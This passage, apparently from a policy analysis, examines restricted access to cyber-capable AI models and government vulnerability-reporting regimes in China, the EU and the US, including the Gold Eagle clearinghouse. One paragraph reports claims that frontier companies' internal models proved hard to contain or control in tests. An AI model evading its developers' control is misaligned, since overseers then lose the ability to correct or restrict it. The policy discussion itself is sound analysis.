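The best reply to complaints about exclusion is that most people don't need the model themselves. When Mozilla fixes a flaw, everyone who updates Firefox benefits. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify a bank's website, and the library's developers have patched it. Giving the model to every owner of those devices would have been far less useful than giving it to the few people able to correct the code.

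This argument supports Anthropic's decision to start with widely used software, but it covers only part of what defenders do. Suppose that flaws in that software cause 40% of a hospital's break-ins, and stolen passwords and badly configured systems cause the rest. If suppliers with early access fix half of those flaws in time, the hospital suffers 20% fewer break-ins without using the model itself. It gets no help with the other 60% of break-ins, and its staff still have to install the patches.

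Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle argues that this is where small organisations lose most. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she accepts that access controls can slow the spread of attack techniques and raise attackers' costs. But she says large companies can make up for a missing tool with staff and money, while a small public body may have been relying on the tool because it lacks staff. Baloo offers no measurements, but Mozilla's 100 contributors and the maintainers' backlog fit her account of who has spare capacity.

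Both companies are trying to reach small organisations through suppliers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes partners that build the company's models into their own security products and services. More than 35 such offerings had been announced by September. Anthropic allows approved firms to sell finished security work, or defensive products whose users cannot direct the model. A clinic could buy a list of its security weaknesses this way, as the 2025 proposal for differential access suggested, without being vetted itself.

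OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water and electricity operators, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. The programme began in the United States, and OpenAI aimed to use up the subsidised access within six months, by about March 2027. The subsidy helps the many defenders who are allowed access but cannot afford it, though a utility that comes to rely on it may have to pay full price afterwards.

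### When vetted access preserves capability

The programmes preserve defensive capability when the person who has to do the work can get approval for that task before it becomes urgent. Otherwise, they shift the capability to someone else, who may not use it to help the person excluded.

| Defender | Effect of the programmes by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large software maker | Preserved, and often ahead of everyone else |
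| Established penetration-testing firm | Mostly preserved, after a wait of weeks |
| Independent researcher | Preserved for confirming flaws, moved to organisations for writing exploits |
| Volunteer maintainer | Largely preserved since October, but limited by time for patching |
| Hospital with no security staff | Moved to its suppliers, which can fix their software but not its settings |
| Incident responder without prior approval | Missing for about two days, or longer if the application fails |

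A two-day wait can take up most of an emergency for a responder such as Hugging Face. Getting approval in advance would help, but the developer can withdraw it. Anthropic reserves the right to end access at its discretion if it sees a breach of its policies, and partners who had broken no rule lost access under the June order.

Whether early access gives defenders an advantage over attackers also depends on timing. The first Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it at building exploits. Organisations that joined in June had at most two months. Maintainers outside Glasswing could not apply for a Mythos model through the verification programme until about two months after attackers could download GLM-5.3, so any head start they got came from other people's patches. In the meantime they had public models that were good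 at finding flaws, so the delay mainly left them without help in proving how dangerous a flaw was.

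## Government records: do restrictions concentrate capability in states?

Anthropic and OpenAI run their own access programmes, but since June 2026 the US government has also had a say in who may use their strongest models. Critics of restriction expected something like this, since their fifth premise is that the capability ends up with states and the firms they favour. Records from China, Europe and the United States mostly show governments gaining access to things that other people still had. The most capable AI models are held by the companies that built them.

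### China's two-day rule

The clearest precedent is a set of rules that China published in July 2021 on vulnerabilities in "network products", a term that covers hardware and software. Since that September, companies have had to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The rules, translated in *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), require each report to name the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics. These details would often give an attacker a good start on exploiting the flaw.

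The rules also bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has a fix, unless two ministries agree, and from giving an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who found Copy Fail could probably have told the Linux developers, as Theori did, but could not have warned a foreign emergency response team. The Wassenaar members, by contrast, had exempted that kind of exchange from export controls in 2017.

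Western accounts sometimes describe a stricter rule than the translated text contains. Microsoft (2022) wrote in its Digital Defense Report that the government must be told of a flaw before the product's owner is. The text does not require that order, and it only encourages independent researchers to report to the ministry. The practical difference is small because, as *Sleight of hand* explains (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a researcher who tells a company doing business in China starts the company's two-day deadline for reporting the flaw to the ministry.

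One case suggests that the ministry expects prompt reports. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba privately told the Apache Software Foundation about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool that a very large number of programs use. Most security professionals would call this good practice, but a month later the ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Scott and colleagues could not establish whether the ministry relied on the new rules or on a clause in Alibaba's contract.

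### Who receives the reports

Cary and Del Rosso used Chinese regulations, membership lists and procurement documents to work out where a report goes:

1. The company files it on the industry ministry's platform.
2. The platform passes it to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and to CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response team.
3. CNCERT/CC adds it to a database that it shares with partner organisations.
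4. Those partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. They also include Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hack of the insurer Anthem, and a university centre that studies attack as well as defence.

This is good evidence that intelligence bodies can read the reports, but weaker evidence of what they do with them. Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with offensive missions "would be negligent" if they ignored such a source, which is a sensible inference. But Cary and Del Rosso do not trace any flaw from a company's report to an attack, and they could not look inside the ministry's platform, because it admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m.

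Other assessments are firmer. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states outright that the intelligence service exploits flaws submitted to the government. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, from the security company Recorded Future, concludes that the rules give the state first access to zero-days and, together with contests and contractors, probably sustain one of the world's largest reserves of them. In 2017, the company's statistical analysis indicated that the intelligence service was withholding serious flaws from its own public database while its hackers used them.

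That database is supplied by a separate programme, which people often confuse with the 2021 reporting rule. Under the programme, 151 security companies undertake to give the intelligence service flaws every year. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from its membership requirements that the companies owe at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. The number actually submitted could be higher, or lower if some companies fall short. The programme grew from 15 companies in 2016, well before the reporting rule, so China's intelligence service would have had a large supply of flaws without the rule.

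### Whether zero-day attacks increased

Microsoft reported that hackers based in China used more zero-days in the year to June 2022, and wrote that the increase "likely reflects" the first full year of the rule. Its view deserves attention because it monitors attacks on so many customers, but it backed the claim with examples instead of counts by country. It also reported that the worldwide number of publicly disclosed zero-days was about the same as the year before.

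Some of the examples fit the explanation badly. Hackers were already exploiting a flaw in SolarWinds' Serv-U software in July 2021, before the rule took effect. A flaw in Microsoft Exchange came to light at a Chinese hacking contest in October 2021, and attackers were using it within days, which suggests the contest was the source. Microsoft was more cautious in its blog post *Nation-state cyberattacks become more brazen as authoritarian leaders ramp up aggression* (2022), writing that China's collection of zero-days "appears to have increased" after the law.

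Cary and Del Rosso treat Microsoft's finding as support for their own, though they concede that less than a year of data is too little to show a trend. The rule very probably gave Chinese intelligence more flaws to choose from, but nobody has shown how many attacks resulted.

### What other people lost

If the rule had diverted reports of flaws from software makers to the state, makers outside China should have received fewer reports. Scott and colleagues looked for such a drop in about 24,100 published records from Apple, Microsoft, Red Hat, VMware and F5. They checked three dates: the first draft of the law in July 2020, publication of the rule in July 2021 and its start that September. They found an effect in some circumstances, but it was "not as large, consistent, or discernible" as they had expected. Their data covered less than a year under the rule, and companies credit a researcher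 some time after receiving a report, so they could have missed a slow decline.

The record is different for industrial control systems, which run factories and power stations. CNCERT/CC's public database listed a few hundred flaws in them each year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Delay may explain part of the fall, since nobody is allowed to publish a flaw before there is a fix. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that manufacturers were not hearing about the flaws at all. One foreign company told them that it was reporting flaws in its own products to the ministry, receiving none in return, and getting far fewer reports from Chinese researchers than before. This is only one company's account, but it describes a loss to defenders.

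An American restriction seems to have had a clearer effect than the Chinese rule. According to Cary and Del Rosso's summary of *Dragon tails*, reports from Chinese companies dropped significantly after the United States put those companies on its Entity List, which restricts trade with them. Software makers and their customers lost the benefit of those reports.

The state's advantage from a reporting rule depends on how long a flaw stays unpatched. Cary and Del Rosso cite an average of nine days from report to patch in 2018 and 2019. A ministry that learned of a flaw two days after the report would have had a week before the patch came out, plus however long users took to install it. AI has lengthened that period for open-source software. If a government received reports like Anthropic's to volunteer maintainers within two days of their being sent, it would have thousands of usable flaws,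 many of them for months. China's rule applies to any flaw a company learns of, so Chinese companies that use AI to find flaws in their products will also add to the ministry's collection.

### Reporting in Europe and disclosure in the United States

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) also makes manufacturers report flaws to public bodies, but only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The notices go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other affected countries. The Act set 11 September 2026 as the start date for this duty.

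The Act sets a shorter deadline than China's rules but gives a government much less to attack with. Manufacturers must report only flaws that someone is already exploiting, so the notices are mainly useful for defence. Flaws that only the manufacturer knows about do not have to be reported. The Act does not stop researchers from publishing a flaw or telling foreigners about it. The notices still carry some risk, because each describes a flaw that most attackers do not yet know about, and several agencies will hold a copy.

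The United States imposes no general duty to report flaws to the government, so the main question there is what agencies do with the flaws they find themselves. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials review the most serious flaws case by case and decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for offensive use. Keeping a flaw leaves every user of the software exposed to anyone else who finds it. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cyber Disarmament* (2026) argues that disclosure shortens the time in which anyone can exploit a particular flaw but does not remove a state's ability to attack.

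In November 2017 the US government published the rules of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which decides whether agencies disclose the software flaws they find or keep them secret. *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson, 2017) then called on other countries to take the matter seriously, and Britain, Canada and Australia have since published parts of their own processes. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that US agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which they had reviewed in earlier years. It did not report how many they kept, so outsiders cannot calculate the share disclosed.

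Governments may face growing pressure to keep software flaws secret. In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) describes zero-days as a strategic resource and asks whether the United States can obtain enough of them to expand its operations abroad. AI that finds flaws easily would ease that shortage. It would also make rivals more likely to find the same flaws, which is a reason to disclose them.

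### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds. The clearinghouse launched in mid-July as Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) describes its purpose as defensive, which means taking in reports, cutting duplicate scanning and getting fixes to the people who need them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them.

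Like the Chinese platform, Gold Eagle shows the state unpatched flaws, but taking part is voluntary. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that few people would report a flaw there first. Most will continue to tell the maker, who can then start on a patch. Some companies also have a reason to stay away. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) relays a lawyer's warning that a bank that submits its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits.

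The greater worry is what happens to the flaws the clearinghouse does receive. According to the Federal Register, the Treasury was to consult the director of the NSA when setting it up. The NSA protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones. Scott and colleagues observed in 2022 that public documents did not make clear how the government handles flaws it learns of through information sharing, rather than from its own agencies' discoveries. SC Media reported that, when Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day. A published rule barring agencies from using submitted flaws in attacks would address most of this concern.

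Other governments could also steal the reports, which arrive through a system at Carnegie Mellon University. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". In 2023, Cary and Del Rosso advised against an American version of China's database partly for this reason. Moussouris also doubts that the Carnegie Mellon team has enough analysts. If it doesn't, reports could wait weeks or months for review, which would make the database less useful to defenders and more valuable to a thief.

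The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that a state-run clearinghouse lets officials see more of companies' algorithms and model weights. It recommends decentralised disclosure under shared norms instead, with Project Glasswing as the example. The order does not require anyone to hand over weights or code, so the concern is mostly about what a voluntary scheme might become.

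### Early access to AI models

The government's most direct route to strong AI models is the same order's voluntary review, which gives it access to a model for up to 30 days before other partners get it. The order sets conditions on use, confidentiality and disclosure but does not itself limit the government to defensive work.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows how much influence officials can have under a voluntary arrangement. In late June OpenAI limited the model to vetted partners at the government's request and gave officials the partners' names. According to Sobhan, OpenAI also delayed the full public launch, and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The request came within two weeks of the order that had shut down Anthropic's models, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

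The public did lose something, because defenders outside the partner group had to wait for GPT-5.6. That wait ended, and by December anyone could use OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models with their standard safeguards. The government gained influence over who got GPT-5.6 first, which can still be a large advantage if a few weeks are enough to find and exploit flaws that others cannot yet see.

Information about which agencies use the restricted models, and for what, is only partly public. The best-known user is the NSA, whose red teams reportedly used Mythos defensively, to test the agency's own networks, until the June order. The NSA does not disclose which tools it uses against foreign networks, so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses Mythos there too. Executive Order 14409 also directs CISA to help civilian agencies get such models, with defence as the stated aim.

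The NSA's loss of access fits poorly with the fifth premise. One part of the government took a capability away from another part that was using it. A state that meant to keep the capability for itself would presumably have exempted its own intelligence agency.

Allied governments have a stronger complaint. The June order cut them off, and the exemption of 26 June named only American organisations. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to build its own AI. Anthropic had already expanded Glasswing to more than 15 countries, so the allies were not shut out altogether, but their access depended on a government they could not vote out and had little hope of suing successfully. The order therefore concentrated control in one state, while other states, and their hospitals and software companies, lost access.

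On the day the controls ended, John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Governments that see models this way will want to decide who has them. But the comparison is a poor guide to policy on software flaws because models, unlike nuclear weapons, can also help people repair software such as web browsers.

### Stronger models inside the companies

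Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and have had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. It said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

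If that continues, the widest gap will be between a few companies and everyone else, including hospitals and most government agencies. Executive Order 14409 does little to narrow it. The order's 30 days of early access are counted back from the date when a developer plans to release a model to partners. If a company never plans to release a model, there is no such date, and the government has no clear point at which to ask for it under the framework.

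These firms don't seem to be favoured by the state, either. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Commerce Department had shut down its best models. The companies have the capability because they built it. VUPEN, the French firm that kept selling exploits to approved governments after the 2013 export controls, fits the critics' description much better.

Safety rules could widen or narrow this gap, depending on what they cover. If a company needed a licence only to release a model, its staff could still use an unreleased model that defenders could not buy. The draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal use, so at least someone outside the company would know what it had. Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which supports rules that cover internal use. The Hugging Face break-in supports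 them too, because most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### The case for a state role

Governments know things about attackers that software companies don't: intelligence agencies learn which industries a foreign power wants to spy on or sabotage, and police learn which ones criminal gangs are attacking. Cybersecurity Dive reports that experts who were sceptical of Gold Eagle's scanning still saw value in using that knowledge to tell maintainers what to patch first. The order matters because thousands of flaws are waiting for patches. Lorenc called telling people about a flaw and what to do about it "a really important role for the government". His company runs its own coordination hub, so he had no obvious interest in praising an official one.

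A power company may run specialised equipment that it cannot patch, so it needs advice on other ways to protect it. Markets serve small or poor customers of this kind badly. Executive Order 14409 directs the White House budget office to look for grant money for people developing AI that detects flaws. Such grants would spread this capability more widely.

Alex Stamos, who organised the June open letter, sees no need for the clearinghouse and told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing "a great job". But he also wants the government to rebuild CISA, which Congress had already assigned to warn people about flaws. He objects mainly to the Treasury's part in the clearinghouse and to the cuts at CISA, so his position is closer to that of the defenders of a state role than his first remark suggests.

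The argument that governments are more accountable than companies is harder to judge. Voters can remove a government, courts can overrule it and Congress can question its officials, as a House committee did in July. Nobody outside Anthropic had such powers over its choice of Glasswing partners. But public control is an advantage only where officials have to publish their rules and reasons. The June order was not based on any published standard, and Commerce kept its list of approved organisations secret.

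### Access gained and access taken away

| Measure | What the state gained | What others lost |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 rule | Early reports of flaws, which intelligence bodies can read | Freedom to publish or share abroad, and probably some reports on industrial systems |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Early warning of flaws under attack | Little beyond the work of reporting |
| US disclosure process | Use of the flaws it keeps | The chance to patch those flaws |
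| Gold Eagle | Copies of reports that people choose to send | Nothing so far, unless someone steals or misuses the reports |
| Early access under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days with a new model | Up to 30 days' wait, if the developer takes part |
| GPT-5.6 release | Influence over who went first | Access, until the wider release |
| June order against Anthropic | Control over who could use two models | Access for at least 18 days, including for parts of the NSA |

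In most of these rows, the state gained much more than anyone else lost. The critics are right that governments use safety and security measures to gain greater access to the capability. There is less evidence for their claim that everyone else goes without, since the losses from restrictions on AI models have so far lasted only days or weeks for most people. China's rule is the critics' strongest example, because it has lasted for years and combines state access with limits on what researchers may share.

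The American measures could come to resemble it if Congress made early access compulsory, set no limit on how long everyone else waits, and kept an exemption for federal activity like the one in the July FRONTIER Act. The government would then have a lasting lead over the defenders it is supposed to help. An outsider could check for this by comparing the dates on which agencies, partners and the public each got a new model, but neither the developers nor the government publishes those dates in one place.
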